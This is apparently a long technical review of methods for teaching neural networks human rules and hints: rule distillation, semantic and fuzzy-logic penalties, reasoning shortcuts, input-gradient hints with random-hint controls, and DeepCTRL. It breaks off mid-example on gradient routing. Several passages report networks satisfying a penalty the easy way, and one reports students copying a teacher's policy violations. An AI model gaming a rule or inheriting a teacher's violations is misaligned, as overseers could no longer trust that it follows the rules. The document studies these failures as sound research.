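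In *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022) criticise work on such rules for offering only better accuracy as evidence that a network has captured them.

### Why a student may not absorb its teacher

The student in these experiments may have been unable to represent the rule. Its filters cover only three to five words at a time, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the sentence. A word such as "fun" therefore produces the same response before "but" as after it, unless "but" falls within the same window. The teacher avoids this limitation because it runs the network on clause B separately, but no training target can give the student information that its design discards. ELMo would help because its numbers for "fun" can reflect which side of "but" the word is on. Krishna and colleagues found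 that after training, ELMo's numbers were similar for words within the same clause and different across the two clauses.

The rule also had few chances to affect training. Krishna and colleagues found the "A but B" pattern in 11 per cent of the training sentences but only 3.5 per cent of the labelled phrases. The label and the rule presumably agreed on many of those phrases, so the teacher's predictions would have added little to the labels.

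A similar obstacle arises when a rule links several predictions. Hu and colleagues tested this on named entity recognition, where a network marks each word as part of a person's name, an organisation's name and so on. One of their rules forbids invalid tag sequences, such as the start of a person's name followed by the middle of an organisation's. With these sequence rules, the F1 score (a balance of missed and false entities) rose from 89.55 to 91.11 for the teacher but only to 89.80 for the student, so most of the benefit stayed outside the student's weights. The student tags each word largely independently, so it cannot ensure that neighbouring tags fit together. Hu and colleagues give much the same explanation.

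A teacher can also be too advanced for its student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares teachers for small language models by how well the gradient each one produces points towards correct answers. It reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters gained little from the predictions of a much larger model, and did better when its teacher was a copy of itself with a correct solution in its prompt. A student with 1.7 billion parameters could make more use of a larger teacher.

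### When distillation is worth trying

The "but" rule is a poor example of why distillation is useful, because the rule is easy to apply at prediction time. The program only has to find the word "but" and run the network once more on the words after it. Other rules depend on privileged information, such as a librarian's subject headings, which a new article may not have yet. The teacher could use this information during training, but only the student would be available at prediction time. Even a small gain in the student would then be worth having, and it should be measured against the plain network rather than the teacher.

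Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a student network can benefit from this kind of teaching. They trained on 4,999 film-review sentences with 27,747 sentiment labels from 203 paid online workers, some of them unreliable. Their method estimates each sentence's true label from the network's prediction and each worker's record, then corrects that estimate with the "but" rule. It trains the network on the corrected estimates and also uses them to update the workers' records.

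Averaged over 50 runs, the student's accuracy was 78.85 per cent and the teacher's was 79.22. AggNet, a similar method without the rule, reached 78.47, and a network trained on the true labels reached 79.26. The student's gain over AggNet was statistically significant and closed almost half of the gap between AggNet and the network trained on the true labels. The rule probably helped this student more than the one trained on SST2 because it helped to correct the labels, and SST2's labels were already fairly good.

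On named entity recognition, the student's F1 score averaged 62.69 over 30 runs and the teacher's averaged 64.06, so applying the rules at prediction time again improved the score. Chen and colleagues emphasise a 2.6-point lead over AggNet, but the student was only 0.5 points ahead of the best competing method they ran themselves.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can take a rule written in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it into soft logic. In *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) use a model with the rule in its prompt as the teacher. The student starts as the same kind of model but gets only the question, and learns to reproduce the teacher's behavior with the rule.

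One rule required the model to refuse harmful requests disguised as role play while still answering harmless ones. Another required it to write negatively about a fictional president's environmental policies and positively about everything else the president did. The figures are percentages of correct behaviour, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Training examples | Trained on answers only | Distilled student | Teacher with the rule |
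|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8 | 64.9 | 74.6 | 90.7 |
| Refusals | 64 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| President | 8 | 54.4 | 63.2 | 84.3 |
| President | 64 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 90.0 |

The student network learned more from the teacher network than from sample answers, but never matched it. Yang and colleagues had first tuned the teacher on corrected examples, because smaller models used as teachers often misinterpreted the rules and passed their errors on to the student.

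They also trained the student to match the teacher's hidden values at every layer, which turned out to be essential. On a made-up arithmetic operation (add two numbers, then add 1), a student with 32 examples got 97.4 per cent right with this extra target and 28.2 per cent without it. Output probabilities alone may carry too little information about how the teacher used the rule. Hu and colleagues' method transfers only these probabilities, which amount to a single number for a "but" sentence.

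More recent methods let the student write its own answers and use the teacher to correct the probability of each word. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* to move long instructions from the prompt into the weights. On medical questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4 per cent without the instructions, 66.4 with them in the prompt and 76.3 after distillation. Since the distilled model outscored the prompted one, it probably learned something besides the instructions. Ye and colleagues point out that, in a related experiment, the student also trained on problems that the prompted model never saw. They also picked the stage of training with the highest test accuracy, which biases the reported score upward.

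Their comparison of teachers is relevant to Hu and colleagues' design, in which the teacher changes along with the student. Accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle was 18.8 per cent with a changing teacher and 53.9 per cent with a frozen one. On medical questions, it was 50.0 and 56.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues' teacher is less likely to drift because true labels supply part of the loss. But a frozen teacher would also avoid the problem in the earlier table, where the teacher's predictions shift partly towards the labels.

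Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, ran a test much like the KL measurement on "but" sentences. They put a distilled student's instructions back in its prompt, which should make no difference if the student has absorbed them. In 8 of 14 settings it made the student worse. One model answered 74.8 per cent of medical questions correctly without the instructions and 65.3 per cent with them, although before distillation the same instructions had raised its score from 60.0 to 73.2 per cent. In some other settings the instructions still helped, a sign that the student had absorbed only part of them. Adding a loss term that keeps the answers with and without instructions alike removed most of the damage, but all the experiments used a single random seed.

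Students also copy a teacher's failures to follow a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the conversations of two teachers, one that broke a policy and one that complied, to the actions they took, so that the training sets differ only in those actions. Only the students of the teacher that broke the policy broke it too.

Checking the teacher's answers against known labels is one safeguard. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), the teacher's prompt contains a written procedure, and the teacher produces up to four explanations for each training example. The student learns from the first explanation that ends in the correct label. This removes wrong answers, but the check misses cases where the teacher reached the correct answer without following the procedure.

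## Penalising broken rules and reliance on the wrong inputs

Distillation turns a rule into target probabilities for the network to imitate. A rule penalty works more directly, by measuring how far the outputs break the rule and adding that amount to the loss. A similar penalty can discourage a network from relying on inputs that a person considers irrelevant. In both cases, training reduces the penalty in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the way the person intended.

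### A loss for broken rules

With the trade-off weight α, the total loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{rule}}$$

Many papers instead write the total loss as the data loss plus λ times the penalty. The two forms differ only in overall scale when α = λ/(1 + λ). In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) choose the weight to make the gradients of the two terms about the same size, so that neither dominates training.

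The penalty needs a gradient, so the rule has to become a formula involving the network's probabilities. One way to do this is the semantic loss. Suppose the network gives a separate probability for each of several statements, and someone draws "true" or "false" for each statement with those probabilities. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies the rule:

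$$L_{\text{rule}} = -\log \sum_{w \,\text{satisfies the rule}} \;\prod_i p(w_i)$$

Here w assigns true or false to every statement, and p(w_i) is the probability the network gives to statement i having its value in w. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced this loss and reports results at or near the best at the time for classifying images when only some have labels.

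Take the rule "if A then B", where the network gives A probability a and B probability b. The rule fails only when A is true and B is false, which has probability a(1 − b). The semantic loss is therefore −log(1 − a(1 − b)).

Fuzzy-logic losses instead treat a and b as degrees of truth. In Łukasiewicz soft logic, which Hu and colleagues used, the rule's truth value is 1 − a + b, capped at 1. The penalty is the shortfall from 1, max(0, a − b).

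Other fuzzy logics define the connectives differently, and this affects learning. For "A and B", product logic multiplies a and b, Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two, and Łukasiewicz logic uses max(0, a + b − 1). *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports results for networks that learned to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. They read 91.7 per cent of digits correctly with product logic, 87.5 with Łukasiewicz and 82.9 with Gödel. Gödel logic probably did worst because only the smaller value receives a gradient.

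Fuzzy implications can also stop producing a gradient early. The Łukasiewicz penalty is zero whenever b is at least a, so a network that gives both statements a probability of 0.5 gets no further signal from it. Flinkow and colleagues tested the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score under small changes to an image. They compared fuzzy losses with their own loss, whose gradient persists after the network satisfies the rule. After training with the fuzzy losses, an automated search found no violation for 92 to 95 per cent of images, but a formal verifier could not confirm the rule for any of the images it checked. With the new loss, the verifier confirmed the rule for 46 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The losses also differ in other ways, such as the range of values they use, so the persistent gradient may not explain the whole difference.

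A penalty does not guarantee that the network obeys the rule. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. If a network predicts the burglary, the earthquake and the alarm separately, a penalty makes predictions that break this rule less likely but still possible. If the program instead computes the alarm from the other two predictions, the results always follow the rule, though they can still be wrong.

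For some rules, the semantic loss adds nothing to the methods already described. In the obesity rule, the condition is that the article cites obesity research, which is observed. When the condition holds, a is fixed at 1 and the loss reduces to −log b. Its signal at B's logit is then 1 − b, which is exactly the advice gradient that Das and colleagues derived. Rule penalties behave differently when the network also has to predict the condition.

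### Two ways to satisfy "if A then B"

Suppose the network predicts both A and B, each through a logistic function. The slopes of the semantic loss at the two logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_A} = \frac{a(1-a)(1-b)}{1-a(1-b)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_B} = -\frac{a\,b(1-b)}{1-a(1-b)}$$

Training moves against the slope, so it lowers A and raises B at the same time. Dividing the size of the second slope by the first gives b/(1 − a), so training pushes harder on B than on A only if a + b is more than 1.

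| a | b | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.17 | +0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.37 | +0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.82 | +0.08 |

Advice should be most useful in the last row, where the network is confident of A and has not yet learned to recognise B. But the penalty mostly lowers the network's confidence in A. The Łukasiewicz penalty has the same problem, with signals of −0.09 for A and +0.01 for B in that row.

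This is logically valid, because if B is false then A must be false, and sometimes the prediction of A is the mistake. The rule does not specify which of the two to change. Someone who trusts the network's prediction of A could block the gradient through A so that only the prediction of B changes, but the rule could then no longer correct a wrong prediction of A.

### A digit that the network never learned

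In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue tested whether networks take the easy route in practice. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced the labels of all the 6s with the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. Each training example combined a labelled image of another digit, an unlabelled 6 and a rotated copy of that 6. They averaged the results over ten runs.

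| Method | Overall accuracy | Rotated 6s not classified as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy loss) | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Matrix method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Without the rule, the network classified about two thirds of the rotated 6s as 9s, so the rule's condition held often enough to be useful. With the semantic loss, the condition never held, so the network satisfied the rule emptily on every test image, without recognising a single 6.

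The plain network also recognised no 6s, so the semantic loss did not reduce accuracy on that digit. The 12-point fall in overall accuracy came from other digits. Most of it may have occurred because the network stopped predicting "9" altogether, even for upright 9s, which would lower accuracy by about ten points.

Three other methods also recognised no 6s. One was a technique that Li and colleagues published in 2022 to prevent this kind of shortcut.

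Two methods did learn the digit. DeepStochLog expresses rules as a probabilistic grammar. Takemura and Inoue's own matrix method turns each rule into a row of a matrix whose columns stand for statements such as "this image is a 6". They argue that their method makes the network predict a single digit, whereas the semantic loss lets it spread the probability of "9" over all the other digits.

This explanation seems incomplete. The matrix method uses the Łukasiewicz form of "and", so if the rule enters as a single constraint, the violation is again a − b, and lowering A would reduce it as much as raising B would. NeurASP, another system that ties each output to a definite statement, recognised no 6s. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that such a tie is not enough by itself.

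The unlabelled images in this experiment were also all 6s, so a method that raised the probability of "6" for every unlabelled image would have succeeded without using the rule's condition. Adding unlabelled images of other digits would test for that.

The remedies were also less reliable in other settings. When 9 was the missing digit, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2 per cent of the 9s and the matrix method 65.6 per cent. On USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, DeepStochLog recognised 56.6 per cent of missing 6s and 10.7 per cent of missing 9s, while the matrix method recognised 42.4 and 19.4 per cent.

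### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy every rule and match every label while getting the intermediate concepts wrong, which is called a reasoning shortcut. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The network receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label indicates only whether the digits differ, and a fixed rule computes that answer from the network's prediction for each digit.

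A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. In 20 training runs, all the networks learned to predict the labels, but 11 had the digits swapped. Nothing in the data favoured the correct reading, so the two readings were about equally likely. The error would appear only if someone used the digits for another purpose, such as adding them.

Takemura and Inoue studied a harder case with the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but it can satisfy the other two while misreading the digits. If it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, those sums become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, which are both true. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 also satisfies both sums.

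With these four sums, no method read more than 41.1 per cent of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, since the digit 2 must then be read as 2, which determines the other digits. NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4 per cent and the matrix method's to 68.3 per cent, but accuracy with the semantic loss stayed at 19.1 per cent. Two more sums raised accuracy to 99.5 per cent with the matrix method, but to only 27.1 per cent with the semantic loss.

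So a complete set of rules is necessary, but training may still fail to find the one reading that fits. Some of these failures may also come from the set-up. DeepProbLog, a system that combines networks with probabilistic logic programs, stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout, far below guessing. A shortcut cannot explain that score once the sums rule out every wrong reading.

Van Krieken and colleagues say the most reliable remedy is to label the concepts themselves, which is expensive. In the two-digit example, a few labelled images of 0 and 1 would probably rule out the swap.

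### The dispute over independence

The semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of separate statements, which treats them as independent given the input. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues argued that this assumption biases networks towards arbitrary certainty. They used the example of a traffic light whose red and green lights must never both be on.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, repeated the experiment using a handwritten 1 for a light that is on and a handwritten 0 for one that is off. When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, labelled as violations, the networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When every pair satisfied the rule, the networks answered "both off" whatever the images showed. Faronius and Dos Martires concluded that the certainty came from leaving out the negative examples, not from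 independence.

Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task contains no reasoning shortcut. Only a pair of 1s breaks the rule, so the negative examples reveal what a 1 looks like, unlike those in the task with swapped digits.

The independence assumption does matter there. If the only information available is that two binary digits differ, the prediction should give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. A network with independent outputs can come closest to this by giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each digit, but that puts 0.25 on all four pairs, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", so the correct label, "different", gets a probability of only 0.5. To predict the labels well, the network has to give a high probability to either "0, 1" or "1, 0", which may be the wrong pair.

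Van Krieken and colleagues prove that networks with independent outputs can represent this kind of uncertainty only in rare cases, such as when the rule gives no information about one of the concepts. They also trained a network that predicts the pair as a whole, with a loss that favours all consistent readings equally. It predicted 99.7 per cent of the labels correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the digits was 7 points, compared with 55 for the independent network. It still could not identify the correct reading. On the traffic-light task, its accuracy on the digits was 75.7 per cent, compared with 99.9 for the independent network.

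The two papers are compatible because they concern different tasks. For human advice, the result with missing negative examples may be more important. A person usually states a rule because it always holds, so the training data contain no example that breaks it, and the network can then easily satisfy the rule with "both off", without using the images. Faronius and Dos Martires note that in some other settings, such as training with labels for only some examples, the penalty is added to an ordinary loss. That should help, but in the experiment with the missing 6, labels for the other nine digits were not enough.

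### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong inputs

People can also give hints about inputs. Suppose one of the 500 words used as inputs for the diabetes articles is the name of a journal, and the network has learned to treat that name as evidence for type 2. A person could mark the word as irrelevant without knowing the right label for any article.

To use this hint, training needs a measure of how much the network relies on the word. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) uses the input gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each input changed a little. A simple penalty adds up the squares of the slopes that a person wants to be zero:

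$$L_{\text{hint}} = \sum_d m_d \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

Here p is the predicted probability, x_d is input d, and the mask m has a 1 for every input marked as irrelevant and a 0 for the rest.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. Here the loss contains the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input, so training must also compute how that gradient changes with the weights, which requires a gradient of a gradient. The software makes one backward pass to compute the input gradients, then another through that calculation to compute the weight gradients. The extra pass adds time and memory.

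With a single logistic output, the slope for the journal's name is w·p(1 − p), where w is the weight on that input. Shrinking w reduces the penalty as intended, but so does pushing p towards 0 or 1. If w is 2, the slope is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and only 0.02 when p is 0.99. The network can therefore satisfy the hint by becoming overconfident while still using the journal's name. Measuring the slope at the logit, where it equals w, avoids this problem.

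A slope also describes only small changes around one example, but a word is either in an abstract or not. A curved function can be flat both where the word is absent and where it is present, and still rise steeply in between.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) reports that networks trained with input-gradient penalties can learn decisions that generalise, even when the training data are ambiguous about which inputs matter. If nobody can supply detailed hints, a variant of the method produces several classifiers that rely on different inputs, so that a person can choose between them. The 2018 paper states the approach's underlying assumption that if input gradients faithfully describe how a network behaves, constraining them should change its behaviour.

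### Human attention as a hint

The best-known test of this approach uses questions about photographs. A network asked what colour some bananas are may answer "yellow" without using the image, because that is the usual answer in its training data. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this reliance on common answers by giving the training and test questions different distributions of answers.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records from earlier research in which people were given a blurred photograph and a question, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. The records covered about 6 per cent of the questions. Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) uses them to rank the regions of each image by importance to people. It also ranks the regions by importance to the network, which it calculates for each region by adding up the slopes of the correct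 answer's score with respect to each of the region's features.

HINT then penalises the network for each pair of regions that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If people considered the bananas more important than the market stall, but the network's importance scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall, the penalty for that pair is the difference, 0.3. The network continues to train on the correct answers at the same time.

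HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49 to 46.73 per cent. The network already calculated an attention weight for each image region, so Selvaraju and colleagues also tried applying the same penalty to those weights. That gave 39.37 per cent, no better than without any hint. They explain that attention only controls what reaches the later layers, which may still make little use of it. To check, they hid one region at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.10 with the ranking by attention and 0.48 with the ranking by gradients.

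The hints also seemed to change what the network relied on. The correlation between its importance scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18 on new images. In a separate test on image captions, people judged the HINT network's explanations more reasonable in 49.9 per cent of comparisons and the original network's in 33.1 per cent.

In the same year, Wu and Mooney published Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), which uses two penalties. One applies if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important region does. The other applies if the region that matters most for the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more. Accuracy on VQA-CP again rose substantially.

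### The same gain from random hints

Accuracy and agreement with human attention had both improved. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, changed the hints to test whether the better agreement had caused the better accuracy. They reversed the human scores, so that the penalty favoured the regions people had ignored. They also replaced the scores with random numbers, which either stayed fixed or changed every epoch. The table gives the accuracy on VQA-CP test questions, averaged over five runs.

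| Hints | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the hints made almost no difference to accuracy. All the versions were significantly more accurate than the baseline, but did not differ significantly from each other. They also tended to get the same questions right. The HINT networks with human and random hints were both right or both wrong on about 91 per cent of questions.

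Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the hints with a penalty that pulls the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. If this penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss, the combined signal for the correct answer is (1 − p) + (0 − p), which reaches zero at p = 0.5. This is equivalent to a blended label in which the correct answer counts half. The penalty raised accuracy to as much as 48.9 per cent, even though it contains no information about images or questions.

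The likely reason is that all these methods weaken the network's reliance on which answers were common in training. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set, and the reverse is true in the test set. With human hints, HINT raised test accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent. On questions with numerical answers, which depend heavily on locating and counting objects, it rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 per cent. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent. A network that had learned to use the images better should have improved on both sets.

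HINT with human hints lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent on VQAv2, a version of the dataset in which the usual answers stay the same. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on VQAv2, but they had continued training on all the questions, including those without hints.

The human hints were of some use. The correlation between the network's sensitivity and human attention was 0.01 without hints, 0.05 to 0.06 when HINT used random hints and 0.10 when it used human ones. On VQAv2, HINT's accuracy fell about two points less with human hints than with random ones. But even with human hints, 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 80 per cent of SCR's depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

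So the network absorbed a little of the advice and its accuracy improved, but absorbing the advice did not cause most of the improvement. Nobody could have known this without the random hints. Krishna and colleagues had already shown, by testing the "but" rule with 100 random seeds, that a reported gain may have little to do with distillation. The HINT result is more troubling in one way, because its gain was large and repeatable.

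The same control would suit most of the methods described so far, including K-CLN. However, it cannot show that a network ignored the advice, because a network can follow advice without becoming more accurate.

### Better explanations without better decisions

Shrestha and colleagues recommended reporting training accuracy as well as test accuracy, and building artificial datasets in which the relevant part of every image is known. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built such a dataset by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added a cue that often indicated the label, either a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. In the main test, the cues were random, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

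One study compared penalties on input sensitivity with a simpler use of the same hints, in which the network also trains on copies of the images that show only the clothing.

| Use of the hint | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on sensitivity outside the clothing, or on mismatch with its outline | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the importance falls on the clothing |
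| Training on the clothing alone | 4.8 points | Smaller improvement |

The penalties mainly improved the explanations, which is what they measure. Training on the clothing alone changed the decisions more, because it removes the cue from some of the training images. It worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the label, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

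Dembinsky and colleagues checked this by showing the networks only the clothing or only the cue. After training on the clothing alone, the networks generally relied less on the square or the background and more on the clothing. The sensitivity penalties had a weaker and less consistent effect. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by its accuracy on the same random-cue test that they report.

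They did not test random hints, and suggest trying deliberately uninformative ones in future work. Their results still give some evidence that the hints' content mattered, because the gains depended on whether the mask could remove the cue. A general effect like the one in VQA-CP would not obviously depend on that.

*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and penalised explanations that differed from experts' markings. The explanations focused more on the medically relevant regions, while accuracy stayed about the same. That may be enough for a doctor who only needs to see where the finding is, but it does not show that the network's diagnosis depends more on the right region.

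Hints should be most valuable when there are very few examples. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained networks to tell foxes from cats with 50 images. Accuracy was 59.4 per cent without hints and 61.0 with a gradient penalty, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of about 11 points. A new method reached 75.0 per cent with the same kind of hints. On a bird dataset with 30 training images, the figures were 62.7, 67.3 and 77.7 per cent, in the same order. Repeating the experiment with random hints would show how much of the new method's large gains came from the hints' content.

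*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) ran such a control on language models trained to grade conversations. Some models trained on grades alone, some on grades with written explanations, and some on grades with random words in place of the explanations. The real explanations consistently gave the best results, so their content mattered. But words drawn at random from the explanations also gave better results than grades alone, perhaps because the extra noise prevents overfitting. Random words from a dictionary generally did not help.

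Random words also worked better when they came from explanations of the same grade than when they came from all the explanations. These words carry information about the grade even without sentence structure, so part of the benefit of a written explanation may come from its vocabulary rather than its reasoning.

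## Rule controls set at use and masks on the gradient

A rule penalty requires choosing the trade-off weight α before training, and changing it means training again. But the best weight depends on how often the rule holds, which may differ between the training data and the data the network is used on later. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepCTRL, a network trained with many values of α so that a user can choose one afterwards.

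### One network for every rule strength

DeepCTRL has two encoders, small networks that each turn the input into a list of hidden values. The data encoder produces the list $z_d$ and the rule encoder produces $z_r$. DeepCTRL multiplies them by 1 − α and α, puts them end to end and passes the result to a final block f, which makes the prediction. The same α weights the two losses:

$$\hat y = f\big([\alpha z_r,\ (1-\alpha) z_d]\big), \qquad L = \alpha L_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,(1-\alpha) L_{\text{data}}$$

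Each small batch gets a new random α. At α = 0, the rule encoder's values all become zero and the loss contains only the error on the labels, so only the data encoder learns. At α = 1, only the rule encoder learns, and only from the rule. Seo and colleagues draw α from a distribution concentrated at the two ends, with about 80 per cent of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. Drawing evenly from the whole range worked less well.

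The factors α and 1 − α are gates on hidden values, as in K-CLN. Unlike K-CLN, DeepCTRL has a rule loss that pushes predictions towards the rule, and its final block learns to work at many gate settings.

### How one loss can swamp the other

The factor ρ corrects for a difference in scale between the rule loss and the label loss. Suppose the rule loss starts at 50 and the label loss at 0.5. Without ρ, at α = 0.1 the rule contributes 5 and the labels 0.45, so the rule makes up 92 per cent of the total and raising α further changes little. DeepCTRL sets ρ to the ratio of the two initial losses, here 100. This raises the labels' contribution to 45 and lowers the rule's share to the intended 10 per cent.

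The rule loss in the pendulum experiment described below was much larger than the label loss. When Seo and colleagues sampled α uniformly, the rule dominated at every value above 0.1. They also tried joining the two encoders' outputs without multiplying them by α. That model followed the rule very closely but predicted less accurately than DeepCTRL did at intermediate values of α.

DeepCTRL computes ρ once, before training, and recomputing it after every epoch gave similar results. But equal losses can have very unequal gradients, so ρ does not guarantee a balance. A simple check is to vary α after training and see whether the predictions change.

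### Rules that have no gradient

A rule written as an equation usually gives a loss with a gradient, but a statement such as "higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease" does not. DeepCTRL handles such rules by running the network twice. Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 130 and a predicted risk of 0.40. The program raises the pressure by a random amount of up to 10 per cent, keeps the other inputs the same and predicts again. If the new risk is 0.37, the rule loss is 0.03, the size of the drop. If the risk rises or stays the same, the loss is zero.

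A network that ignores blood pressure therefore has a rule loss of zero, which is another case of empty satisfaction. Larger changes to the input produce larger rule losses, and in the heart-disease experiment they also raised the prediction error whenever α was above zero.

### Pendulums, prices and patients

The first test used a simulated double pendulum, which has two rods joined end to end. The network had to predict the pendulum's angles and speeds a tenth of a second ahead. Friction drains energy from the pendulum, so the rule required the predicted state to have no more energy than the current one. Seo and colleagues trained on 18,000 states, tested on 9,000 and averaged the results over ten runs.

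DeepCTRL had a lower error and higher compliance than a network without the rule at every value of α. Its error was lowest at α = 0.2 on the validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) and at α = 0.4 on the test data. Compliance was about 60 per cent in both cases. Since measuring compliance requires no labels, a user could choose α for new data by finding the value that gives the same compliance rate.

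High values of α made the network follow the rule more often but predict less accurately. These aims can conflict because a network that always predicted a pendulum at rest would obey the rule perfectly. Seo and colleagues needed α above 0.6 to get more than 90 per cent compliance on the validation data. On the test data, both methods fell short of that target, with 80.2 per cent compliance for DeepCTRL and 71.6 per cent for a fixed penalty chosen by the same standard.

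In a later summary with the same title, Seo and Arik (2022) report that raising the fixed penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1.0 increased compliance from 0.7 to 0.9 without reducing the error. The compliance of 0.9 is hard to reconcile with the 71.6 per cent unless the figures come from different data.

The other baseline was a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training according to how badly the network breaks the rule. With settings chosen for low validation error, it had a higher test error and lower compliance than the other methods. Its test error was lower than the others' when the settings were chosen for compliance, but only half of its predictions satisfied the rule.

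The retail test was to forecast weekly sales, with the rule that raising a product's price should not raise its sales. Seo and colleagues grouped products by the correlation between price and sales. Among products with a correlation below −0.1, DeepCTRL had an error of 0.042, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.041. It did better than the plain network in the groups with correlations below −0.2 and below −0.3, and the best α rose as the correlation got stronger. The Lagrangian method became unstable in the −0.3 group.

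They then took the networks trained on the −0.2 group and tested them on the −0.1 group. The best α fell from 0.45 to 0.3, and DeepCTRL's error was 0.045, against 0.050 for the plain network. On products whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was zero and the forecasts were much worse. The comparison somewhat favours DeepCTRL, because Seo and colleagues appear to have picked the best α using the same data they used to report the error.

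The third test, on heart disease, shows most clearly what the control can do. Seo and colleagues divided patients into those who fit the blood-pressure rule (high pressure and disease, or low pressure and no disease) and those who did not. They trained on a group in which most patients contradicted the rule, then tested on groups with different proportions of the two.

| Patients | Share who fit the rule | Best α |
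|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 30% | 0 |
| Target 1 | 77% | 1 or higher |
| Target 2 | 50% | Between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 40% | About 0.5 |

On Target 1, the error kept falling until α reached 1.4, outside the range used in training. The benefit depended on how often the rule was true, which is good evidence that the rule's content mattered. But to choose α, the user has to know which mixture their data has, or have enough labels to find out.

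On the training mixture, the plain network did better than DeepCTRL at every α, including zero. Setting α to zero removes the rule encoder's contribution, but the final block has still trained with the rule, so turning off a bad rule does not undo its effect on training.

### Deciding which weights an example can change

A person may instead want to control where a network stores what it learns, so that they can later remove that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which people label some of the data by topic or behaviour, and masks on the backward pass determine which weights each example can change. The forward pass is unchanged.

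In code, the method replaces a hidden value h with $m h + (1-m)\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is a copy of h that the software treats as a constant. The sum equals h for any mask m, but only the first term passes a gradient back. A mask of 1 lets the whole gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it.

Take a network with one input, a general hidden unit and a removable one. The weights from the input are 0.4 and 0.2, and both weights to the output are 1. A batch contains two examples:

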